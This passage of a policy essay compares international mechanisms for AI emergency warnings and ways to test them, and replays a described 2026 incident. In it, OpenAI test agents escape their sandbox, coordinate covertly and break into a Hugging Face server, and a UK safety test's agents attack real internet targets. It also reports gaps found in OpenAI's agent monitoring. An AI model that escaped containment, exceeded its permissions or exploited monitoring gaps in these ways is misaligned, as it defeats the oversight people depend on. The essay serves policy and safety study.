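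Governments have since amended the regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. The extra level may help a committee that cannot agree on a simple yes or no. The amended regulations still do not allow WHO to send investigators into a country that refuses them, and the United States has left the organisation.

### An agency with inspectors

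Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wants something closer to the IAEA. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account of his remarks to Politico, reports that he would personally prefer such an agency within the UN but would leave the options open so that nobody rejects it merely for being part of the UN. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also made the comparison to the IAEA.

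The IAEA was founded in 1957. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, using measurements, seals and cameras. If the figures do not match and the country cannot explain why, the agency's board can report the case to the Security Council.

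After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme that their routine visits had missed. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples. In North Korea, the inspectors raised the alarm in good time, but governments could not agree on an effective response. Inspectors found in 1992 that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration, and the agency took the case to the Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

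Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues that the UN should take on a similar role for AI. So far it has treated AI as something countries receive, and it lacks technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work. Inspections at nuclear sites also reassure people in countries that could never run such checks themselves. Britain's and America's institutes already test frontier models, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance.

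The comparison with the IAEA has a serious weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five it recognises as nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency would have to start with two of those five, the United States and China, because the frontier laboratories are there. AI is also harder to measure. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but nobody can draw a similar line for an AI model. A thief can also copy a model without removing the original.

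| | 1986 convention | Health regulations | IAEA inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A release that could affect safety abroad | Two yeses to four questions | Nothing, checks are routine |
| Who acts first | The country where it happened | That country, or WHO if it hears first | The inspectors |
| Deadline | Immediately | 24 hours after assessment | Regular visits |
| If a country stays silent | Others can ask questions | WHO can ask and expect a reply in 24 hours | The board can go to the Security Council |
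| Where it failed | Ruthenium-106, 2017 | Slow response to Covid-19 | Iraq before 1991, North Korea |

The health regulations are the best starting point for AI warnings. Victims and outside researchers have discovered several of this year's incidents, and an international office could use what they know if it had the same right as WHO to follow up unofficial reports. Inspectors could come later, and the warning office would help them decide where to look.

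### Tools made before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much in advance. They argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its own industry through a treaty, and that China cannot accept outsiders examining its model weights and training. They think it may take a crisis to change this, so governments should prepare agreements now and keep them ready, an approach they call second-best.

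The 2016 agreement to phase down HFCs, greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, is an example of preparing a text in advance. The United States had led the drafting years earlier, so governments could move relatively quickly when the politics changed. A ready-made AI agreement would need a fixed core that sets out what countries must do and how others check it. It would add modules for different crises, such as a financial crash or a biological weapon, and use existing enforcement bodies. Governments could also agree beforehand on red lines that would trigger a particular procedure, such as threat reporting, if crossed.

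Some of this does not need a treaty. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write a procedure for cross-border AI incidents, and experts could build back-channels like those between cybersecurity agencies, which helped during the 2017 WannaCry attack. Wilkinson and colleagues would also give the AI security institutes a formal role in crises. The institutes' network would host rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already trust each other, such as those in the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

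This is the most practical of the proposals, because each part is useful even without the others. But companies voluntarily let the institutes test their models, and they may show less to testers who could later help shut those models down. A crisis team should therefore have its own legal right to information.

It is less certain that a crisis would make governments cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from past crises that lasting rules are most likely when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all major powers equally, the experts have standing and a coordinating body already exists. The July break-in did most of its damage to one company and had one obvious culprit. Consistent with their analysis, it led to declarations and a channel between two governments, but no new institution. An American agent that shut down a Chinese hospital would be far more serious, but it would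 not harm all major powers equally, and the two governments might argue over blame as they did over Covid-19.

### A platform at the United Nations

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a more ambitious plan in November 2025, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. Under the plan, the General Assembly would authorise a global platform to set standards, share information about risks, coordinate emergency responses and exercise some power of oversight. States would gradually take on binding duties through conventions.

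The level of discussion would depend on the danger. Technical staff would deal with routine risks, and specialised international organisations with risks to their own sectors. Risks that could affect whole systems would go to national representatives and, if necessary, senior leaders. The UN Scientific Panel would help identify and classify the risks. This role would go beyond summarising research, so the Panel would probably need a new mandate.

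Under the World Internet Conference's plan, countries would respond to the worst cases by quickly acting together to suspend hazardous research, stop dangerous deployments, and restrict the flow of money and technology. The plan cites the WHO emergency committee as a precedent, but that committee can only advise, and governments ignored much of its advice in 2020. Stopping a company's research would require a treaty with much stronger powers, or governments that each agreed to use their own powers. The plan does not settle who would declare the emergency or whether a state could refuse to take part.

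The plan's appendix suggests an international classification of AI risks, similar to the IAEA's scale for nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7 and on which Chernobyl is a 7. This smaller idea would be easier to adopt. It would help any office that collects warnings from many countries, and it could give Washington and Beijing the shared severity scale they lack.

The United States would probably distrust the plan because many contributors work for Chinese companies and institutions, and because the text criticizes export controls and "small cliques" of countries that write rules for others. The plan's emergency measures do not depend on those criticisms. They are close to the emergency response and cross-border cooperation that China's ambassador requested at the Security Council, so China might at least discuss them seriously.

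### Meeting when a model crosses a threshold

The September Call proposes that states meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. For that to happen, somebody has to measure the model and tell the states.

Developers know their models best, but a company has a reason not to run the decisive test if the result could lead to a meeting of states about its product. National institutes are more independent, but Accascina points out that the British and American ones test under voluntary agreements, so a company could withdraw, and the institute might not be free to share the results with a foreign government. International testers would be the most credible, but the United States and China would be least likely to open their laboratories to them.

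The testers' access matters as much as their independence. To catch a case like the Hugging Face break-in, they would need to test unreleased internal models with the safety filters off, and have enough time to find the limits of what those models could do.

One way around the problem is to use two triggers. A training run above a set amount of computing power could oblige the developer to let independent testers in, and the test results would determine whether states should meet. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, and California's law already uses it to define which developers are covered. It is a poor guide to ability on its own, because researchers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it, but here it would only determine when a test is due.

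The threshold also has to be low enough to leave time to act. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, it should be no higher than

T = D / 2^(t/d)

Here D is the level of ability that worries governments, t is the time between the test and the meeting, and d is the time the ability takes to double. Suppose governments fear agents that can work alone for 100 hours, and the time agents can work alone doubles every four months. If it takes three months to finish the tests and call the meeting, the threshold should be about 59 hours. If it takes six months, it should be about 35. These numbers are invented, and the rule would fail if ability jumped suddenly, but the example shows that the threshold should be lower when governments take longer to meet.

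A low threshold would give an early alarm, but several companies would cross it within months of each other, and ministers would soon stop attending meetings. States could meet in person only for the first crossing and receive a written notice for the rest. The Call does not specify what they would decide when they met. A realistic first agenda would be to check who has tested the model, how well the company protects its weights, and which countries need to prepare.

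### Starting without the leading states

The strongest objection to all these plans is that the countries with the most advanced laboratories may not join. The United States objected even to the UN Scientific Panel, which can only write reports. When the UN appointed the panel's members, an American diplomat said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer. China did not sign the September Call either.

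The number of signatories had grown to more than 30 countries by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). Stubb argues that both powers would benefit from guardrails. Støre hopes the G7 and the G20 will take up the subject, because they are more focused than the UN.

Other supporters would begin with a smaller group. IPS Journal cites two bodies that governments set up quickly, the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989. The task force started with a few countries and now influences banks almost everywhere, partly because it publishes lists of countries that fall short of its standards. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford made a related proposal in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December for a new organisation to set AI standards,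 modelled on those of global finance. He sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI.

These precedents are encouraging about speed but less so about membership, since the United States helped found both bodies and a small AI group would have to work without it, at least at first. The group's members could still exchange the traces that agents leave on victims' computers, agree on a single form for warnings, and staff their focal points. They could also accept notices directly from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to share information about serious incidents, so willing governments could ask them for it, whatever the US government's view of international bodies.

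A warning office's founding members affect who might join later. The network of AI security institutes includes the United States but not China, so Beijing could see an office built on it as another group of rivals. China belongs to the UN's bodies and wants them to lead, but the United States resists them. The G20 includes both countries but has no staff to run a duty desk. The most promising combination may be a warning office run by the institutes' technical staff and open to any country that names a contact, with political backing from the G20. China could then send and receive warnings without first joining an American-led network.

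### Can anyone check?

The second objection is that nobody could verify whether countries and companies were keeping their promises. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Wilkinson and colleagues are less confident. Some verification tools, such as chips that report where and how they are used, do not yet exist at scale. Until they do, outsiders could watch how models behave through public interfaces, much as financial regulators follow the markets before they inspect a bank. This would reveal little about models used only inside companies.

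How much verification an international body needs depends on its task. A treaty that limits training runs would need inspectors, because a country that cheats could gain a large advantage. A warning system can work despite some cheating, because if half the governments reported honestly, the others would still receive warnings they do not get today. A victim's records could also reveal some of the incidents that governments did not report.

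Companies also hold most of the evidence, and governments cannot easily catch up. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than a major laboratory spends in a week. Komaitis warns that governments may come to depend on companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. An international office would face the same risk of dependence.

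Komaitis proposes building expertise in many places. The internet has no single governing authority, and separate organisations write its technical standards and hand out its addresses. Independent testing centres in many countries could likewise check each other's work and challenge the companies, and no single government could shut them all down. This model suits testing and standards well, but it suits emergencies less well because a country under attack needs to know whom to call. The network of testers could meet that need by sharing one small duty office.

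### Countries without laboratories

Most countries have no frontier developer and could end up under rules that others wrote. The World Internet Conference, using UN figures, reports that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries had joined all of them. These 2024 figures do not include the Global Dialogue, which 163 countries attended this summer, but attending a two-day meeting does not in itself give a country a say in what happens during a crisis.

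Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a February panel at which Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI to aviation. Singapore builds no aircraft, but it has to care how others build and maintain them because millions of people pass through its airport. Countries that only use AI have the same interest in how companies test it. They may also be the first to notice that something is wrong if an agent breaks into systems they own.

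Starting with a small group would make the representation problem worse at first. The problem would matter less if every country had the right to be warned, whether or not it did any testing. Any country could name a focal point, send and receive notices, and ask questions, while the countries with the right experts did the technical analysis. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest regional crisis centres and shared laboratories for countries that cannot afford their own. They also argue that middle powers such as India, Singapore and Switzerland have some influence because they control parts of the supply chain and can offer neutral places to meet.

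## How can these mechanisms be tested before they are needed?

An office that promises to warn every country is useful only if its messages arrive and the recipients know what to do. Governments can test both in advance, as they have long done for nuclear accidents and cyberattacks. The simplest test is a phone call, and the most realistic is an exercise involving dozens of countries.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
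|---|---|---|---|
| Contact check | Somebody calls a focal point without notice | Whether anyone answers, and how fast | Whether that person understands the message or can act on it |
| Tabletop exercise | Officials talk through an invented crisis | Missing plans and powers, disputes over who decides | How fast people would really act |
| Drill with planted signs | Organisers put invented warning signs in front of working staff | Missed alarms, false alarms, response times | How staff handle signs nobody thought to plant |
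| Outside test of monitoring | Independent experts look for gaps in a company's safeguards | Particular weaknesses | That no other weaknesses remain |
| Joint exercise | Several countries handle one invented incident over their real channels | Whether warnings survive translation, hand-offs and secrecy rules | How governments behave when they truly suspect each other |

### What to measure

Organisers should decide beforehand what counts as success, such as a response time or the correct escalation of an alarm, according to the advice that Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, collected from companies that run exercises. One security researcher told Hurley that people who skip this step end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Six measures would cover most AI emergencies:

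- **Time to detect** runs from an agent's first unauthorised act until a person or monitor notices it.
- **Time to decide** runs from detection until somebody with authority chooses a response.
- **Time to notify** runs from detection until the people at risk, or another government, receive a warning.
- **Time to contain** runs from detection until the activity has stopped everywhere.
- **Missed alarms** are the share of dangerous events that nobody reports.
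- **False alarms** are the share of harmless events that set off an alarm.

The UK AI Security Institute contained an incident in July quickly but detected it slowly, which shows why one figure for response time is not enough. The Institute ran a hacking test 122 times, and in ten runs an agent attacked real targets on the internet. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. But the most serious episode lasted 34.5 hours, as The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports, so the Institute needed at least 33 hours to detect it.

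### Does anybody answer?

A contact check takes very little time or money. One duty officer calls another at three on a Sunday morning, reads out a test message and asks who on the other side has the authority to act on it. A test call before June 1967 would have shown Robert McNamara that the Moscow hotline ended at the Pentagon, not the White House.

A few successful calls prove very little, however. If a desk answers all of n test calls, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below

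1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That limit is 53 per cent with four calls a year, about 6 per cent with a call every week, and below 1 per cent with a call every day. The calculation assumes that calls come at random times and that one failure does not make another more likely. It supports the American and Soviet practice of testing their line every hour.

The line between two governments is only one link in the chain that carries a warning. A warning about an escaped agent might pass from an engineer to the company's head of security, then to a national agency, the focal point, the foreign focal point and finally the victim. If each of those five hand-offs works 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain works only 77 per cent of the time. Test messages should therefore sometimes start with an engineer.

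### Talking through a crisis

Think tanks have run many of the published exercises on loss of control. In 2025 Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour scenario at RAND with four groups, who played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and parts of the water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the advisers learned that AI agents were acting on their own and had begun to take control of factories.

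The groups wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed, but they found some steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they doubted that the government could switch off only the most dangerous machines. They also wanted a response plan, but none had been written. Officials can start to fill gaps like these the next morning, so even a two-hour exercise is useful.

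The exercise is much weaker evidence of how a real crisis would go. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The organisers revealed the culprit halfway through, so the exercise could not measure how long participants would take to identify the culprit themselves. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes the groups harder to compare.

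The series that Smith and colleagues began has since added 26 games built on five other scenarios. It also reports that in seven more games, about a foreign campaign to exploit public anger over AI, players again struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. The repetition makes the finding more convincing, although the same organisation designed all the games.

A small change in an exercise's design may reverse its result. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, with AI models playing both sides. In two versions the states avoided war. In a third, the researchers gave one state the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so they could not be certain what caused the difference. They add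 that most games of this kind have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables to support statistical conclusions. Tabletop exercises are therefore more useful for finding questions than for estimating probabilities.

Governments have practised for AI emergencies other than loss of control. The first US federal exercise on AI security incidents, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 experts for four hours to respond to a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. In April 2026 the US Army invited 14 technology executives to the Pentagon to discuss a scenario in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks, as EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* reports. The Army's scenario had a hostile state to deter, but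 deterrence cannot work on the owner of an escaped agent if the owner does not know it has escaped.

### Writing the responses down first

Participants in a tabletop exercise usually hear each other's plans for the first time during the exercise. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes that they exchange those plans beforehand. Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and leave out how AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together after one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reflects the same concern and now treats society's resilience to failures as a separate research area.

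Mengesha explains the danger with an experiment on climate change, in which players had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the point of no return was, investment collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each doubted that the others would invest. AI companies and governments similarly disagree about where the dangerous threshold lies and do not know what the others would do if a model reached it.

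The proposed remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry". An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios. In one, a model might copy itself out of its company but fail to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Each organisation then files a plan in a standard format, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what money or staff it has set aside. The registry's staff compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. Lessons from exercises and real incidents then feed back into the library.

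An invented set of answers to that scenario shows what the comparison could find:

| Organisation | Its plan |
|---|---|
| Developer | Shut the model down and warn others once it confirms that the copy is its own |
| Cloud company | Close the accounts and hand over its records once the developer confirms |
| Government agency | Order a shutdown once the developer confirms |
| Banking regulator | Halt payments once the agency declares an emergency |

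The developer needs the cloud company's records to confirm that the copy is its own, but the cloud company will not release them until the developer has confirmed this. Everyone would therefore wait, even though each plan looks sensible on its own. Changing one line so that the cloud company shares records on reasonable suspicion would solve the problem. Nobody needs a crisis or even an exercise to find this fix.

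Companies have reason to refuse, since a published trigger limits their later choices and they bear the costs while everyone benefits. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and requiring companies to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Mengesha also acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, that officials might mistake a full registry for readiness, and that companies or agencies might steer the choice of scenarios.

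Nobody has reported trying the registry, so its benefits are still theoretical. A modest version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises. Mengesha proposes starting within one country or between two allies, because worldwide agreement is unlikely. That starting point seems right, and the financial penalties could wait until somebody has shown that the plans are worth enforcing.

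### Planting warning signs

In a drill, organisers plant signs of trouble while staff do their ordinary jobs. The organisers might add fake records of an agent leaving notes for other agents, or run a harmless program that behaves like one trying to escape. They then record how many signs staff report and how long each report takes. OpenAI could use such drills to check whether its staff meet the 30-minute targets it has set itself since the summer.

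A drill needs harmless cases as well as dangerous ones, or staff could score perfectly by reporting everything. It also needs enough of both, because a team that catches all ten planted signs might still miss up to 26 per cent of real ones, by the same arithmetic as for the phone calls.

Operators should also practise shutting systems down. Eurasia Review's article on the logistics agent calls for operators to demonstrate under stress that they can withdraw an AI system's authority from every process to which it has delegated work. Independent records should confirm the result, and staff should show that they can carry on without the system. One start-up has already paused its testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. A useful exercise for OpenAI would be to order the shutdown of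 every copy of one model and then have somebody else search for any still running.

Drills that use a real model have an additional problem, because the model may notice that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This would make a drill too pessimistic, whereas the usual fear is that it would be too optimistic. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a drill could help a company compare two models even when it could not show how often either would misbehave.

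People can also confuse a drill with reality. On 9 November 1979 somebody mistakenly sent a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the American air defence command, and aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article warns that AI tools could now summarise an invented event several times and lose its exercise label, so that an officer sees what look like several independent reports. It recommends labels that stay attached to exercise data, permissions that expire when the exercise ends, and deliberate attempts to make the safeguards fail. The opposite mistake is as dangerous for AI monitoring, because staff who have just been through a drill may take the next real alarm for another one. They should have to treat each alarm as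 real until a named controller tells them otherwise.

### Outsiders inside the company

The most informative test of a company's monitoring so far took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to find out how much of its internal agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether the agents could in principle disable or get round the monitoring. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the instructions it gives its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the work as a pilot. It was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although the two overlapped.

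METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that could in principle have let an agent hide some of its actions from the monitor or exceed its intended permissions. It also estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

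That range matters because a monitor cannot catch what it never sees. The share of dangerous events a company catches is

caught = c × s

where c is the share of activity the monitor covers and s is the share of dangerous events it recognises among those. With s at an invented 95 per cent, the company would catch between 71 and 89 per cent of all dangerous events, and miss two to six times as many as the monitor's own error rate suggests. Even this assumes that dangerous events are equally common in both places. An agent that knew where the monitoring stopped could do its worst work there.

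The results cover the system only as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI reports that it has since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers have not checked the repairs. OpenAI's staff received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers had no independent right to disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Outsiders can therefore conclude that the monitoring had real gaps in July, but not that it is sound in December.

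An earlier test at Anthropic had a milder result. David Rein of METR spent three weeks examining part of the company's monitoring and security, and METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own risk report. The two results can't be used to rank the companies, since the tests covered different systems. The Anthropic exercise also produced a set of agent records containing covert attacks, which could serve as planted signs in later drills.

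Longer access may let evaluators answer questions that they cannot answer in three weeks. On 16 November Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, following models through training, testing and internal use. They will look for models trying to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which corrects one fault of the summer's arrangement. A company still has to invite such a team, so the companies with the weakest monitoring may never have one.

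Government institutes have done similar work on products. In July 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found that they worked about half the time when combined with another technique, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The experts had time and good access, yet they at first dismissed a finding that mattered, as OpenAI's on-call staff did a year later under much more pressure.

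### Exercises between countries

The network of AI security institutes has run joint tests since 2024. In one round in 2025, institutes from several countries gave AI agents the same tasks in different languages and compared how they had scored the answers. The institutes learn from this to measure in the same way, as they would need to in an emergency. But they do not rehearse an emergency, because nobody has to alert a minister urgently or decide what to tell a rival state.

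Nuclear safety has a fuller programme of exercises. Under the 1986 notification convention, the IAEA regularly checks that national contact points respond, runs medium-sized exercises on particular procedures, and holds a full-scale exercise simulating an accident every few years. Romania hosted the June 2025 exercise, which simulated an accident at its Cernavodă power station, and more than 70 countries took part. Cyber exercises usually involve more hands-on technical work. The EU's cybersecurity agency has run Cyber Europe roughly every two years since 2010, and NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia holds a yearly exercise in which national teams defend replica networks against live attacks.

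In the nuclear exercises, everyone knows where the reactor is and who owns it, and the weather largely determines which countries are at risk. An AI exercise could not take equivalent facts for granted. In a cyber exercise, teams have to work out from scattered evidence what is happening and who is doing it. An AI exercise should borrow the graded programme and the duty to notify from the nuclear exercises but, like a cyber exercise, begin without telling teams who is responsible.

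The United States and China could start with an exercise involving a fictional company and AI agent, so that neither would have to reveal a real model or how it monitors its networks. Each side would receive half of the evidence, and the organisers would measure how long the two duty desks took to combine it. They should announce the exercise in advance and label every message as practice. Otherwise, Beijing might mistake a genuine notice for another drill and ignore it.

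### Replaying the summer of 2026

These mechanisms can be tested against a real event, the OpenAI case. Suppose three arrangements had existed in May. The first is a reporting rule that combines Mehta's idea of reporting signs of autonomy with New York's deadline, so that a company must tell a government office within 72 hours of learning that an agent has tried to get round its limits, even if it did no harm. The second is the 0-to-5 warning scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The third is an international notice, due within six hours of good reason to suspect that a company's agents have entered systems abroad. To test the third, suppose also that Hugging Face is a Chinese company.

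| Date | What had happened | Reporting rule | Warning scale | International notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to break out and fails, with no sign that staff noticed | Applies, but nobody knows to report | Level 1 | Not yet |
| 12 and 13 May | Agents start a message board, again without a sign that staff noticed | Applies, but nobody knows to report | Level 2 | Not yet |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team sees it | Report due about 29 May | Level 2, arguably 3 | Only if somebody checks where they went |
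| 27 June | Responders see agents exchanging messages and reaching other parts of the network | Report due 30 June | Level 3 | Only if somebody checks where they went |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on a Hugging Face server | Nobody at OpenAI knows | Level 3, with some signs of Level 4 | Applies, but nobody at OpenAI knows |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | No change | No change | Beijing can ask Washington whose agents they are |
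| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | Report due 23 July | No change | Due the same day |

The reporting rule would have worked best. Its first deadline would have fallen about 43 days before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face, and its second 11 days before. The notice would have come a week after the main attack had ended, when it could have helped only with clean-up and diplomacy.

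Agents had reached foreign systems earlier, on the German wiki from May and an Australian government website in June. A notice rule could have made a difference only if OpenAI knew of either incident at the time, in which case a notice should have gone out weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents first messaged each other on 12 May, 68 days before the alert of 19 July that led OpenAI to stop the test. For about the first 14 days, there is no sign that any person had noticed. For the next 32, at least one internal team knew that agents were going online without permission. For the last 22, security responders also knew that the agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network. So the test continued for about 54 days after people had detected unauthorised activity.

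The performance measures therefore depend on the starting point. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, a day to warn Hugging Face and ten days to shut down the last version of the model. Counted from the first sighting in late May, the same steps took about 54, 55 and 64 days. A company that chooses its own starting point will choose the alert, so an outside examiner should start from the first record that any member of staff saw.

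The three arrangements depended to different degrees on somebody understanding what an early sign meant. The reporting rule required only the observation that an agent in a closed environment had gone online, which a junior engineer could report without judging whether the agents were dangerous. To reach Level 3 on the scale, somebody had to connect several events and judge that they were becoming more sophisticated, which nobody with authority did in June. The notice required the most understanding, because OpenAI had to know both what its agents had done and to whom. Rules for the first hours should therefore rest on observable facts and leave interpretation to people who have more time and can see more cases.

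This replay benefits from hindsight, because everyone now knows which of the summer's oddities mattered. The official who received a report on 29 May could have reached the same conclusion as OpenAI's on-call staff did a month later, and filed the report without acting on it. Governments could check for this with a blind version. They would disguise the facts known on 27 June, mix them with 20 or 30 odd but harmless cases, and ask duty officers in several countries which tests they would pause. If most of them let the test from the real case continue, a faster reporting rule would only have led government officials to make the same mistake.
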